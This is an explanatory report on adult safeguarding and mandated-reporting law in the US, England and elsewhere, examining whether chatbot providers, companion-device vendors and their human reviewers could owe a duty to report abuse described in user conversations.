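# Adult safeguarding law and the obligations of conversational AI providers

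## How adult safeguarding law works and what AI providers see

Adult safeguarding is the law and practice of protecting adults who cannot fully protect themselves from abuse, neglect or exploitation. It mainly concerns older people and people with disabilities. It works largely through reports, in which someone who suspects harm tells a public agency, and the agency looks into it and offers help. In the United States these agencies are called adult protective services (APS) and are run by states or counties. In England the responsible agencies are local authorities, the councils that also arrange social care. Anyone may make a report, and many places require some people to do so, as the federal Administration for Community Living's *Mandated Reporting of Abuse of Older Adults and Adults with Disabilities* (2020) sets out. Statutes use several terms for the people they protect, including "vulnerable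 adult", "elder" and "dependent adult". The general term is "adult at risk".

People now also describe this kind of harm to chatbots. The company that runs the chatbot then has a written account of something that a nurse or bank clerk in some states would have to report. Whether the company has, or should have, a similar duty depends first on whom safeguarding law protects, what it protects them from, and how far they can refuse that protection.

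### Protection and choice

American lawmakers largely modelled elder abuse reporting laws on those for child abuse, according to *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse* (Kohn, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). But while a child protection agency can act against the wishes of both parent and child, the state needs a particular reason to override an adult. She is allowed to share a home with a relative who takes her money, decline medical treatment or live in squalor. The California Department of Social Services' *Manual of Policies and Procedures Adult Protective Services Program* states that the programme is not meant to interfere with clients' lifestyle choices or to protect them from all the consequences. England's *Care Act 2014* lists both protection from abuse and control over day-to-day life as parts of the "well-being" that councils must promote.

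Two legal concepts, capacity and undue influence, limit this freedom. Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises, so a person may have capacity to choose where she eats but not to sell her house. Undue influence is pressure or persuasion that overrides a person's free choice, even if she has capacity. California's test for it weighs the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result, but an unfair result alone is not enough to prove undue influence.

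The field is about fifty years old. In 1974 Congress allowed states to spend federal social services money on APS. Kohn and colleagues count sixteen states that passed a reporting statute between 1977 and 1980, and forty-two that had one by 1990. The Elder Justice Act of 2010 authorised dedicated federal grants for APS, but Congress did not fund grants to every state until fiscal year 2021. Voluntary national guidelines appeared in 2016 and 2020, but in a 2021 survey 27 states still saw a need for more consistent practice. The Administration for Community Living (2024), the federal agency responsible for APS, then issued the first mandatory national standards, which bind every state that takes the grants. States have until May 2028 to comply, a deadline that still stood in November 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *Many elder abuse cases go unreported in Michigan*). In England, the Department of Health's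 2000 guidance, *No secrets*, gave councils the lead in coordinating local agencies, and the Care Act 2014 put that role into statute.

### Who counts as an adult at risk

Legislatures define the protected adult in two ways. California's elder-abuse statute uses age or status. It defines an "elder" as any resident aged 65 or over, regardless of health or wealth (Counsel Stack, *California § 15610.27*, 1994). A "dependent adult" is a resident aged 18 to 64 whose physical or mental limitations restrict their ability to carry out normal activities or protect their rights (Counsel Stack, *California § 15610.23*, 2018). Anyone of that age who is an inpatient in a 24-hour health facility also qualifies.

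California has used a different age threshold for APS investigations and services since January 2022. Under Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 15750* (2021), elders are people aged 60 or older, and dependent adults must be between 18 and 59. A healthy woman of 62 is therefore an elder when APS handles her case but not when she sues for elder abuse. The term "dependent adult" may also change. In 2024 the Legislature found it demeaning and ordered a study of replacements, which the California Law Revision Commission's *Terminology Relating to Persons with Disabilities* (2025) continues.

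In England, the duty to inquire depends on the adult's situation. Section 42 of the *Care Act 2014* requires a local authority to inquire when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult in its area has needs for care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect herself because of those needs. The needs count whether or not anyone is meeting them. According to the Act's explanatory notes, she also need not qualify for council services.

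An age threshold is easy to apply because it requires only a date of birth, but it covers millions of people who need no protection. The California manual therefore warns that being an elder or dependent adult creates no presumption of need. The English test is narrower and harder to apply from a distance. A stranger reading a few lines of text often cannot tell whether the writer has care needs, let alone whether those needs prevent her from protecting herself.

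### The recognised harms

The 2024 federal rule defines five harms. States may word their own definitions differently, provided that they do not narrow eligibility or services.

| Harm | Meaning in the federal rule |
|---|---|
| Abuse | Knowingly inflicting physical or psychological harm, or knowingly withholding goods or services that an adult needs to avoid it or to meet essential needs |
| Neglect | Failure by a caregiver, or by a fiduciary (someone entrusted with the adult's affairs), to provide what the adult's health or safety requires |
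| Financial exploitation | Fraudulent, unauthorised or otherwise improper use of an adult's resources for gain, or conduct that cuts the adult off from them |
| Sexual abuse | Any non-consensual sexual interaction, with or without touching |
| Self-neglect | Serious risk of imminent harm because impairment or diminished capacity leaves an adult unable to perform essential self-care, such as obtaining food or medical care or managing money |

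State lists can be longer. California's includes abandonment, isolation and abduction, according to WomensLaw's *Abuse of an elder or a dependent adult* (2025). Its law on financial abuse also covers property taken by undue influence. In England, section 42 names only financial abuse, which covers theft, fraud, pressure over money and misuse of money. According to the explanatory notes, it is named because some definitions of abuse might otherwise leave it out. The statutory guidance gives a fuller list, which includes self-neglect.

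Self-neglect is hard to group with the other harms because nobody else has done anything wrong. Kohn and colleagues report an active debate over whether it is a form of elder abuse at all, though many states require reports of it. The federal definition requires inability, so it excludes a man who could look after himself but chooses not to. California treats self-neglect as a kind of neglect, and the text in Casemine's *Cal. Welf. and Inst. Code § 15610.57* compares an elder's or dependent adult's self-care with that of a reasonable person in a like position. Read alone, that standard comes close to penalising eccentric choices, which is why the manual's protection for life-style choices matters here.

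### One report, from intake to offer of help

Suppose a neighbour in California notices bruises on a 79-year-old woman, hears her daughter hitting her, and telephones the county. Federal standards require Adult Protective Services (APS) to accept reports at any hour and by several methods, including at least one online. At intake, a worker records the allegation and what the neighbour knows about the two women. The older woman has no say in this and probably doesn't know it is happening. She has no right to learn who called, according to the California Department of Social Services' leaflet for clients, *Your Rights Under Adult Protective Services* (2021).

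The worker then screens the report, deciding whether the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect and whether the county has jurisdiction. Nationally, about six in ten reports pass this screening. If the abuse had happened in a nursing home, the county would have passed the report to the long-term care ombudsman. The worker also decides how urgent the case is. The federal rule calls for a visit within 24 hours if there is an immediate risk of death, irreparable harm or significant financial loss, and for a response within seven days otherwise. California's manual allows ten days for less urgent cases.

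The inquiry depends much more on the woman herself. The worker must seek her consent to enter her home and talk to her alone. If she declines, the worker tries to arrange a meeting somewhere else, or with someone she chooses present. Her daughter cannot refuse for her. If the daughter bars the door and the worker has reason to believe there is abuse, the worker asks the police for help getting in.

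The woman may also refuse the investigation. Under *California § 15636* (Counsel Stack, 1994), a victim can withhold or withdraw consent at any time, and APS may act only with that consent unless someone has alleged a crime. This exception is wide, since hitting an elderly parent or stealing from one is a crime. In such cases, according to the state leaflet, APS must complete its investigation and report to the police even if the woman objects.

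The inquiry ends in a finding, which is APS's decision on whether the evidence is sufficient under state law to show maltreatment or self-neglect. If it is, agencies call the report "substantiated." The Administration for Community Living describes APS as a social service whose findings are not civil or criminal legal determinations. The woman cannot veto the finding, although the agency may have little evidence if she will not talk.

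Finally, the worker offers services, which in California can include counselling, food, transport and emergency shelter. The client may refuse all of them. In a training exercise from San Diego State University (2015), a client asks her worker to close the case even though she is returning to a dangerous situation. According to the model answer, the worker may close it and should record the client's choice in her own words.

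If the worker believes that the woman lacks the capacity to give or refuse consent, a court can be petitioned to appoint a temporary conservator with authority over her care or property. Federal standards allow such emergency action only as a last resort to protect life and safety. Under the California manual, incapacity alone does not show that she needs protective services.

An English inquiry has no such fixed sequence and can be anything from a conversation with the adult to a formal plan involving several agencies, according to Plymouth City Council's *The Local Authority’s responsibilities under the Care Act 2014*. Waltham Forest Council's *What is a section 42 enquiry?* adds that it usually begins with the adult's own views and wishes. Legal Action Group's *Safeguarding* explains that the authority must appoint an independent advocate for an adult who has no suitable supporter and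 who either lacks capacity to take part or would have substantial difficulty doing so. Section 42 does not require the adult's consent. An adult can decline help, but the council must still decide whether any action is needed.

### What an AI provider holds

In both countries, the adult has the least control at the beginning, when somebody else decides whether to report. An AI provider, the company that offers a chatbot and holds its users' conversations, would make that decision. It might have a long record of conversations, but unlike the neighbour, it could not see the bruises or the house.

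The provider's servers receive every message so they can produce a reply, and consumer services commonly keep the conversation in the user's account until the user deletes it. They also hold an email address, a rough location from the internet connection, and sometimes a name from a payment card. They have a home address or a verified age much less often. Many providers also run classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories such as self-harm or violence and flag those that score above a threshold. Some send a portion of the flagged conversations to human reviewers. Employees never read most of the other conversations.

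Flags of this kind may miss a lot. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,498 prompts, half of them risky for an older user and half safe. Researchers wrote 500 examples, and a language model generated thousands more on the same pattern. Five existing safety filters caught between 5.7% and 38% of the risky prompts. One of them, Llama Guard 3, sorted risky prompts from safe ones with 63.3% accuracy before retraining on the new material and 96.2% after. Some chat models recognised up to 95% of the risky prompts when asked directly. The low catch rates are therefore due more to what developers had trained the filters to find than to limits on what software can detect.

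The study is limited as evidence about safeguarding, however, because it counts a prompt as risky only if the writer is identifiably an older adult, as when someone frail asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. This excludes a carer's account of harming his mother.

How much a provider can know also depends on the product. General assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answer questions on any subject, and a user may mention abuse only once, while asking for help with a letter to the bank. Older people use these tools too. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 University of Michigan poll in which 55% of Americans over 50 had used AI chatbots or voice assistants, though including voice assistants makes this a loose measure of chatbot use.

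A companion chatbot can sustain a relationship with a user across many conversations. Its provider may hold months of messages about the same person, such as a nephew, enough to show a pattern that no single message reveals.

Devices supplied to care services differ because the agency that hands one out knows who has it and where that person lives, and it may employ staff who already have a legal duty to report. ElliQ, a talking tabletop device for older people, has reached many of its users through public bodies such as New York State's Office for the Aging.

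### Three test conversations

Three invented conversations, A, B and C, put these definitions to work. The writer stands in a different relation to the harm in each.

In conversation A, an 81-year-old woman with mental capacity says that her nephew keeps her bank card, and she asks the chatbot to tell nobody. If there is a victim, it is the woman herself. In California her age alone makes her an elder, and the nephew's conduct is financial abuse if he is using the card wrongfully or obtained it by undue influence. But he may just be using it to do her shopping. English safeguarding law applies to adults who need care and support, whatever their age, and she has mentioned no such need.

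Her request for secrecy could be a sign of abuse or simply a wish for privacy. Fan and colleagues, who compare risks by age, class secrecy as sometimes acceptable among younger adults but as a strong sign of hidden abuse among older ones. That may be a fair warning to a reviewer, but a reviewer who used it as a rule for deciding cases would treat an old woman's wish for privacy as a reason to disregard that wish.

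In conversation B, a son says that he locks his mother, who has dementia, in her room while he works. The user is the person causing harm, and his mother takes no part in the conversation, so the chatbot can't ask her what she wants. The case seems to meet England's three conditions easily. California treats unreasonable physical constraint as physical abuse and false imprisonment as isolation, but an act doesn't count as isolation if it responds to a reasonably perceived threat to physical safety. The son would presumably say that his mother wanders into the road. Whether that excuses locking her in while he works depends on facts he may not have mentioned, such as how long he is away and whether anyone could reach her in a fire.

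In conversation C, a man of 58 with a brain injury has stopped his insulin and lives alone in squalor. He is writing about himself, and there is no perpetrator. He is a dependent adult in California if the injury restricts his normal activities or his ability to protect his rights, since he falls within both of the state's age ranges. Under the federal definition, he is neglecting himself if the injury leaves him unable to manage his medication. If he understands the consequences and has had enough of treatment, the law ordinarily leaves the decision to him. It may not be clear from the chatbot's record which is the case, and there may be little time to find out, because a person with type 1 diabetes who stops insulin can die within days, sooner than the seven days the federal rule allows for a report when there is no immediate risk.

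## Reporting duties on named occupations and care providers

Every US state requires somebody to report elder abuse in at least some situations, usually through a statutory list of occupations. People on the list, called mandated reporters, must report suspected abuse or face a penalty. Kohn and colleagues count sixteen states that place the duty on everyone or nearly everyone. Thirty-two of the others require reports from health professionals, and most of those also name social workers, police officers and caregivers, although fourteen states cover only paid caregivers. Entries range from the very broad, such as Maryland's "human service worker", to the very narrow, such as Arkansas's animal control officers.

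Most states had a reporting law decades before chatbots existed, so whether an AI provider has a duty depends on how broadly the general terms in the lists of who must report are interpreted. California is a useful test because its list ends with a catch-all and because it separately requires banks to report, although they provide no care.

### California's list

California's main reporting statute is section 15630 of the Welfare and Institutions Code. Its list of people who must report, as given in Counsel Stack's *§ 15630*, begins with anyone who has taken responsibility for the care or custody of an elder or dependent adult, even part-time and without pay. It also includes the managers and licensed staff of care facilities, "care custodians", health practitioners, clergy, and employees of county APS agencies and local police.

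The duty covers only what these people learn in their professional capacity or in the course of their jobs. A nurse who notices a neighbour's bruises outside work may report them but does not have to. At work, she must report if she sees or learns of an incident that reasonably appears to be abuse, if she reasonably suspects abuse, or if an elder or dependent adult tells her about conduct that would amount to abuse. She does not need proof. The duty covers physical abuse, neglect, financial abuse, abandonment, isolation and abduction. Reporting is optional if she thinks something else endangers the person's emotional well-being.

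A mandated reporter must contact Adult Protective Services or the police by telephone or online, immediately or as soon as practicable, and follow a telephone call with a written report within two working days. For most abuse in long-term care facilities, the reporter must notify the police within two hours. The report includes the adult's name, age and present location if the reporter knows them.

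Failure to report is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. If the failure is wilful and the abuse causes death or great bodily injury, the maximum rises to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. A mandated reporter who is in doubt takes much less risk by reporting. Under section 15634, which the fraud-monitoring company EverSafe reproduces, listed reporters have no civil or criminal liability for a report that the law requires or permits.

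The duty to report belongs to the individual. An employer may set up internal procedures for handling reports, but a supervisor who impedes a report commits the same misdemeanour as someone who fails to make one. People not on the list may report abuse to APS or the police, under Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 15631*. An AI provider outside the list could also do so, though privacy law may limit what it can disclose.

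### Whether an AI provider is a care custodian

Section 15630 does not name technology companies, so an AI provider would have a reporting duty only if it counted as a care custodian. Section 15610.17 defines care custodians as people who provide care or services for elders or dependent adults, and the administrators and employees of many kinds of facility and agency, including support and maintenance staff. The text on FindLaw lists twenty-five categories, among them clinics, home health agencies, camps, fire departments and humane societies. The last category is a catch-all for any other assistance or advocacy agency, or any person, "providing health services or social services to elders or dependent adults".

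Officials describe the reporting duty broadly. According to the California Department of Social Services' *Information For Mandated Reporters*, most people who work with elders or disabled adults have this duty. Santa Cruz Human Services goes further, describing a care custodian as someone who provides "any level or type of care or services" to them. These instructions to the public do not bind a court, and an agency that wants people to report has good reason to describe the duty broadly.

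A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude almost certainly falls outside the definition of a care custodian. Its provider offers the same product to everybody, and having some older customers does not amount to providing social services to elders. Section 15630.1, which places a separate reporting duty on banks, supports this reading. If serving elderly customers made a business a care custodian, bank clerks would already have been mandated reporters and the Legislature would have had little reason to add them. The Legislature also added brokers and investment advisers in 2019, in the act reproduced in LegiScan's *Financial abuse of elder or dependent adults* (2019). California has tended to name the industries it wants to report. Courts are also reluctant to interpret vague terms broadly when the penalty is jail.

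A companion chatbot sold to older people is a much closer case. Suppose a company advertises daily check-ins, medication reminders and conversation for isolated people over 70. Human visitors sent by a charity to do the same things would very probably be care custodians. Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21362*, a related statute on gifts to carers, helps the argument because it also uses the term "care custodian" and includes companionship among its examples of health and social services. It defines those services as ones a dependent adult receives because of her dependent condition.

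But that definition applies only to its own section, and its "because of" test would exclude many users. A healthy woman of 70 might buy a companion app because she enjoys the conversation, not because she is dependent. A court could rule for or against a reporting duty. The case for a duty is stronger if the product has health features or a care agency pays for it.

Even then, the reporter would be a human being, because the definition covers persons, administrators and employees, and software is none of these. If a user tells the device that her nephew has her bank card, no mandated reporter knows until an employee reads the transcript. That employee could be a customer-service agent or an engineer investigating a fault, because the definition includes support staff. A company selling companionship to frail people would therefore be unwise to assume that only its clinicians need training.

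### Arizona and New York

Arizona's list of care providers is similar to California's, but Arizona also includes people who handle an adult's property. The Arizona Legislature's *Duty to report abuse, neglect and exploitation of vulnerable adults* names attorneys, accountants, trustees, people who prepare the adult's tax records, and anyone responsible for "any other action concerning the use or preservation of the vulnerable adult's property". If they discover, while doing that work, a reasonable basis to believe there has been abuse, neglect or exploitation, they must report it immediately. Failure to report is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the unreported abuse was a sexual offence.

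This wording could matter more as AI systems take on errands. A chatbot that suggests a household budget has no responsibility for anybody's property, but the provider of an assistant that pays a user's bills from her account each month arguably has some. The provider would answer that it supplies a tool and that the user is still responsible for her money, and it would probably put that in its terms of service. It could also point out that a person has to "discover" the exploitation, which is hard if no employee is looking.

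Arizona also requires anyone who holds a vulnerable adult's medical or financial records to give them to an investigating police officer or APS worker on written request. An AI provider with no duty to report could still receive a demand for records after someone else reports. It is debatable whether a conversation about insulin or a bank card counts as a medical or financial record.

New York has no general duty to report. Reporting is voluntary under the New York State Senate's *Reporting of endangered adults; persons in need of protective services*, and Kohn and colleagues note that people who report in good faith have civil immunity. However, social services officials must report suspected crimes against people who receive their services, and various professionals must report abuse in certain residential care settings. Pennsylvania's duty is also narrow, covering the staff of home health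 agencies, adult day centres and nursing facilities, and only for physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect by a caretaker.

The New York State Senate's *S. 1828* (2025), introduced in January, would give New York its own list of occupations required to report elder abuse. The bill names dozens of occupations, including dentists and district attorneys, but no technology companies. The duty would apply when an elder comes before a professional acting in an official capacity, or when a caregiver does so and describes facts that amount to abuse. The second situation resembles conversation B, in which the son describes what he does to his mother. If she were 60 or older, a social worker who heard this from him would have to report it, but a chatbot company would not.

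### Banks as a precedent

California's duty on banks and credit unions is the nearest existing model for a duty on an AI provider. Section 15630.1 makes every officer and employee of a financial institution a mandated reporter of financial abuse, but limits what they must notice. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 871* (2026), the duty applies only to an employee who deals directly with an elderly or dependent customer, or who checks or approves that customer's documents, records or transactions. It covers only what she notices within the scope of her job that relates directly to the matter she is handling. If she has no direct contact with the customer, she judges only by the information in front of her at the time. She has no duty to investigate, and she can disregard an accusation if she knows of no other evidence for it and reasonably believes, in her professional judgement, that no abuse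 took place.

If a bank employee fails to report, the bank pays a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or up to $5,000 if the failure is wilful. The criminal penalties in section 15630 do not apply. Only the Attorney General, a district attorney or a county counsel can sue for the civil penalty, so the provision on bank employees gives a defrauded customer no claim.

California added to this duty in September 2026. From January 2028, banks must also send each report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center within two working days, then tell the elder or dependent adult within 48 hours that they did so. They must train their staff every year. Banks face no civil penalty for missing the FBI report or the notice.

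The arguments over AB 871 would probably come up again in any debate about chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 871 (Stefani)* (2026) records the California Bankers Association's objection that more reports would rarely lead to useful investigations. The association added that suspicious transactions are often reviewed by central fraud teams, not tellers, and that these teams may have no immediate access to the customer. It also complained that lawmakers keep adding duties to banks although many scams begin on social media. The committee noted that the bill applies near the end of a scam, after the victim has asked for the transfer. A stronger bill would have required banks to delay suspicious transactions, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because holding people's money could undermine their financial independence.

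At a chatbot company, the equivalent of the bank employee would be the human reviewer who opens a flagged conversation. Software writes the replies, so no employee deals directly with the user as a teller does. The reviewer would have to report what the conversation reasonably suggested, and the company would be liable if she did not. She would not have to search the user's older chats. There would be no duty to report a conversation that no employee had opened.

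That last feature would give a chatbot company an incentive to have people read fewer conversations, including those in which someone is in danger, because doing so could reduce its liability. A bank, by contrast, cannot easily keep its staff from seeing transactions, because it has to process them. A legislature that copied the bank rule would need to set a minimum level of human review or attach the duty to something other than a person's knowledge. It would also have to name outside contractors if companies use them to review conversations. A maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation might not change much at a large AI company. Reviewers also often would not know the writer's age, which a bank can usually check in its own files.

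### Devices supplied by care services

Reporting duties are clearer when a care service supplies the device, because trained staff may be in contact with the user through it. HomeCare (2022) reported that New York's Office for the Aging was placing ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, in more than 800 homes, and that local aging offices were helping to choose the recipients. The device offers daily check-ins and help with wellness goals. According to Aging in Place Technology Watch, state staff can also use it to send users video messages. ElliQ's maker gives agencies a toolkit that covers client recruitment, forms and device setup.

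In New York, a case manager who learned of exploitation from a conversation on a device could generally choose whether to report it. In California, a case manager at an area agency on aging, which runs local services for older people, would have to report it because state law names employees of these agencies as care custodians.

Reporting depends on what information the device sends to staff. South Korea's Hyodol, a ChatGPT-powered doll that local governments lend to older people living alone, sends them limited information. Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026) reports that about 14,500 of the dolls are in use. With the user's prior consent, welfare workers can receive recordings related to sleep, mood, meals and pain. The company's head said the company otherwise used voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's chatbot.

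Emergency alerts also go to people. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* describes a doll that alerts a guardian or the official in charge by mobile phone when the user holds its hand for more than three seconds. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) adds that the dolls notify relatives when their sensors detect an emergency. Korea's automated care calls initially collected even less information. *CareCall* (2020) describes a system that telephoned contacts of COVID-19 patients twice a day and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing.

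These designs serve people who may fall ill alone. A woman who tells her doll that her nephew has her bank card has not reported pain or pressed an alarm, so the welfare worker may never hear of it. Alerting relatives can also make things worse if one of them is taking the money.

Newer systems can pass on more information. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day test of a voice assistant called ARC with 80 older adults. After each of the 473 sessions, a second language model wrote a summary that could include "safety signals", which helped the researchers monitor participants' safety. If a California care agency used such summaries, a mention of a missing bank card could be enough to trigger the reporting duty of a worker who read it. Participants were generally more comfortable with ARC using their data than with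 sharing it with clinicians or care partners, so some might confide less once they knew who read the summaries, though the study did not test this.

Oliveri (2026), in *Deploying AI Companions in Elder Care*, advises care operators to route worrying patterns to human staff under escalation rules set in advance. He would also ban scripts that encourage residents to keep concerns from staff or family. His advice covers companions in senior living communities and in clients' homes, and devices that families buy and bring into a facility. Alerts from these family-bought devices may go to the family or the manufacturer and never reach the facility's staff.

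### Nursing homes and their contractors

The Social Security Administration's *Reporting to Law Enforcement of Crimes Occurring in Federally Funded Long-Term Care* sets out a federal reporting duty for long-term care facilities that received at least $10,000 in federal funds in the preceding year. Each individual owner, operator, employee, manager, agent or contractor of the facility must report any reasonable suspicion of a crime against a resident to the federal health department and the local police. They must do so within two hours if there is serious bodily injury and within 24 hours otherwise. Anyone who fails to report can be fined up to $200,000, or $300,000 if the failure makes the harm worse, and the department can bar them from federal health programmes.

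Baker Donelson's *Nursing Home Reporting of Reasonable Suspicion of a Crime* (2014) lists nursing facilities, hospices that work in long-term care facilities, and residential facilities for people with developmental disabilities. WHCA's *Reporting of Crimes* (2025) also includes assisted living. This matters for AI vendors because senior living communities are among their main customers.

When a facility contracts for companion devices, the vendor becomes its contractor, but the reporting duty falls on individuals and the vendor is a company. Read literally, the duty would cover a self-employed technician who services the devices, because he is both an individual and a contractor. It would not clearly cover the vendor's employees, who have no contract with the facility.

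That literal reading would oddly exempt a nurse who works in a nursing home but has her contract with a staffing agency. A court might therefore treat a contractor's staff as covered, at least when they work with residents. A vendor's employee who reads residents' conversations from an office in another state is less like the agency nurse, but she may know more about a crime than anyone in the building. The statute does not require the person to be on the premises or to provide care.

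The facility must notify each covered individual of the duty every year. It could remove much of the doubt by writing the duty into the contract and naming the employees who can see residents' conversations.

### Clinicians who review chats

A licensed clinician may have a duty to report even when her employer has none. A nurse or psychologist hired by an AI provider to read flagged conversations is still a health practitioner under section 15630. She reads the conversations as part of her job, which is enough for the duty to apply. San Francisco Behavioral Health Services (2023) uses the same test for its own clinicians, who must report what they learn in their professional capacity or within the scope of their employment.

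On the statute's wording alone, the clinician should assume that she has to report. The company might object that the user is not her patient and that she is reviewing content, not treating anyone. But the statute does not mention patients. It covers knowledge gained in a professional capacity "or" in the scope of employment, and the second half would add very little if a clinical relationship were required. The objection still has some force, because the Legislature was presumably thinking of people who meet the adults they report on.

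The duty to report is individual, so the clinician would not meet it just by passing the case to the company's safety team. When several mandated reporters share the same knowledge, they can agree that one of them will report, but anyone who learns that the report was not made must then make it. Arizona lets employees of health care institutions comply by following the institution's own reporting procedure, but an AI company is unlikely to count as such an institution. A manager in California who told the clinician not to report because of a confidentiality policy could be guilty of impeding a report.

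The reporting duty is harder to enforce across borders. California protects elders who live in the state, but a company's reviewer might work in Texas or Ireland under a different licence. A California prosecutor would have difficulty prosecuting her there, and the law where she works may impose a different duty or none.

### The bank card in conversation A

If the 81-year-old woman in conversation A lives in California, whether anyone must report depends on who else learns that her nephew keeps her bank card.

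| Who learns of it | Duty to report in California |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because no employee opens the conversation | None |
| A reviewer for a general assistant, with no clinical licence | None, but the reviewer may report voluntarily |
| A nurse who reviews conversations for the same company | Probably, if she reasonably suspects financial abuse |
| A case manager at an area agency on aging, through an alert from a device | Yes, if she reasonably suspects financial abuse |
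| A bank clerk whom she tells while withdrawing cash | Yes, on reasonable suspicion, unless the clerk has no other evidence and reasonably believes there was no abuse |

Her single sentence may not be enough to support a reasonable suspicion, since she has not said that money is missing or that she wants the card back. The case manager could phone her and ask, but a reviewer who reads the conversation the next day usually cannot, and has to decide from a few lines of text.

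The woman's request for secrecy does not remove the duty from anyone in the table. Section 15630 exempts clergy who hear of abuse in confession, but it does not exempt anyone because an adult with capacity objects. Doctors, nurses and psychotherapists need not report what an elder tells them if they know of no independent evidence and reasonably believe the abuse did not occur. But this exception applies only if the elder has a diagnosis of dementia or mental illness, or is under a conservatorship because of one. This woman has neither, so a nurse who believed her account would have to report it against her wishes.

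## Reporting duties on everyone

In California, a reviewer with no clinical licence who reads conversation A has no duty to report the nephew. In Texas she might, because the duty there applies to any person with "cause to believe" that someone is abusing, neglecting or exploiting an elderly or disabled adult. In June 2020, the Administration for Community Living counted fifteen states with a universal duty to report. Kohn and colleagues later counted sixteen, but they included states where the duty covers nearly everyone, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that another state has changed its law.

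The agency also asked whether a duty on everyone weakens reporting laws, and how a state can tell everyone about it. A neighbour may never have heard of the duty, but a large AI provider has lawyers who can look it up. The words "any person" also seem to include the company as well as its staff.

### Six universal duties

The duty in the Texas Legislature's *Human Resources Code* dates from 1981. The Florida Senate's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) applies the duty to "any person" and lists nine groups as examples, from physicians to investment advisers. Syfert's *Criminal penalties* (2025) reproduces Florida's penalty for people who "knowingly and willfully" fail to report. The other four laws in the table are Nova Scotia's Adult Protection Act, Japan's 2005 elder abuse act (article 7), article 434-3 of France's Penal Code, and Ireland's 2012 act on withholding information about offences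 against children and vulnerable persons.

| Place | Protected adult | Trigger | Recipient | Penalty for not reporting | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Anyone 65 or older, or an adult whose disability substantially impairs self-care or self-protection | Cause to believe there is abuse, neglect or exploitation | Department of Family and Protective Services | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Civil and criminal immunity, except for bad faith or malice |
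| Florida | An adult whose disability or infirmities of ageing impair daily living or self-protection | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect | Central abuse hotline | Up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine | Immunity unless clear and convincing evidence shows a lack of good faith |
| Nova Scotia | A person of 16 or over who suffers abuse or poor care at home and cannot protect or care for themselves because of disability or infirmity | Information indicating that the adult needs protection | The responsible minister | Up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine | No lawsuit, except for malice or lack of reasonable cause |
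| Japan | Anyone 65 or older | Discovery of apparent abuse by a caregiver that seriously endangers life or body | The municipality | None | Officials must keep the reporter's identity secret |
| France | Anyone unable to protect themselves because of age, illness, disability or pregnancy | Knowledge of deprivation, ill-treatment or sexual assault | Judicial or administrative authorities | Up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine | None in the article itself |
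| Ireland | A person whose dementia, mental disorder, intellectual disability or lasting physical impairment severely restricts their ability to guard against serious abuse | Knowledge or belief that another person has committed a listed offence, and information that could materially help the police | The Garda Síochána, the national police | Up to a year in prison and a fine in the lower courts, more on indictment | Mainly the ordinary legal privilege for good-faith reports to the police |

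These laws cover different harms. The laws in Texas, Florida and Nova Scotia include self-neglect, so the man in conversation C could fall under all three. The French and Irish duties apply only if someone else caused the harm, and the Japanese duty applies only if a caregiver did.

Theft alone triggers no duty to report in Nova Scotia, France or Ireland. Japan treats a relative's misuse of an old person's money as abuse, but requires people only to try to report it when there is no serious danger to life or body. The woman in conversation A is 81, and her age alone makes her count as elderly in Texas, though it would not be enough in Florida.

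The laws also treat confidentiality differently. Texas applies its duty "without exception" to people whose professional communications are confidential, including attorneys and clergy. Florida sets aside most professional privileges but keeps those of lawyers and clergy. Nova Scotia's duty covers even confidential or privileged information, while France exempts people bound by law to professional secrecy. Ireland allows a defence if the victim has made known that they do not want the police told, although the Act presumes that a vulnerable person lacks the capacity to form that view unless someone shows otherwise.

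In British Columbia, by contrast, the Adult Guardianship Act allows anyone with information that an adult is suffering abuse or neglect and cannot seek help to report it to a designated agency, which must then look into it. People who report are protected from lawsuits unless they acted falsely and maliciously. Reporting is voluntary for most people, though staff of licensed care homes have separate duties. An AI provider there could report conversation B with legal protection, but would not commit an offence by not reporting it.

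### The case that companies must already report

Universal reporting statutes arguably already apply to AI providers. They bind every "person", and in law a company is a person. On this argument, a company that stores a description of abuse has the belief or knowledge that triggers the duty. The adult lives in the state or country whose law imposes the duty, and the law has no exception for online services. The company would therefore have to report, even though no legislature has mentioned chatbots.

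No well-known prosecution or ruling has applied any of these six laws to an online service. The two Florida cases in Stetson University's table concern a hospital and a bankruptcy trustee. The argument therefore rests on the wording of the statutes and general rules of criminal law, and each of its premises is open to challenge.

### Is a company a "person" with this duty?

The general definition of "person" for Texas codes includes a corporation and any other legal entity, unless the statute or context requires otherwise. Florida and Ireland have similar definitions, and France makes companies criminally liable for most offences. A legislature can easily limit a duty to human beings. Indiana's universal duty, as quoted in USC's *State Mandated Reporting*, falls on "an individual". Under that wording, an employee of an AI company might have to report, but the company itself would not.

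Texas banking law gives some support to the argument that the universal duty can apply to companies. Under the Texas *Finance Code*, a bank employee who suspects exploitation of a vulnerable customer must tell the bank, and the bank must assess the matter and report it to the state within five business days. A bank that does so need not make "an additional report" under the universal duty. This exemption would be unnecessary if the duty never applied to companies.

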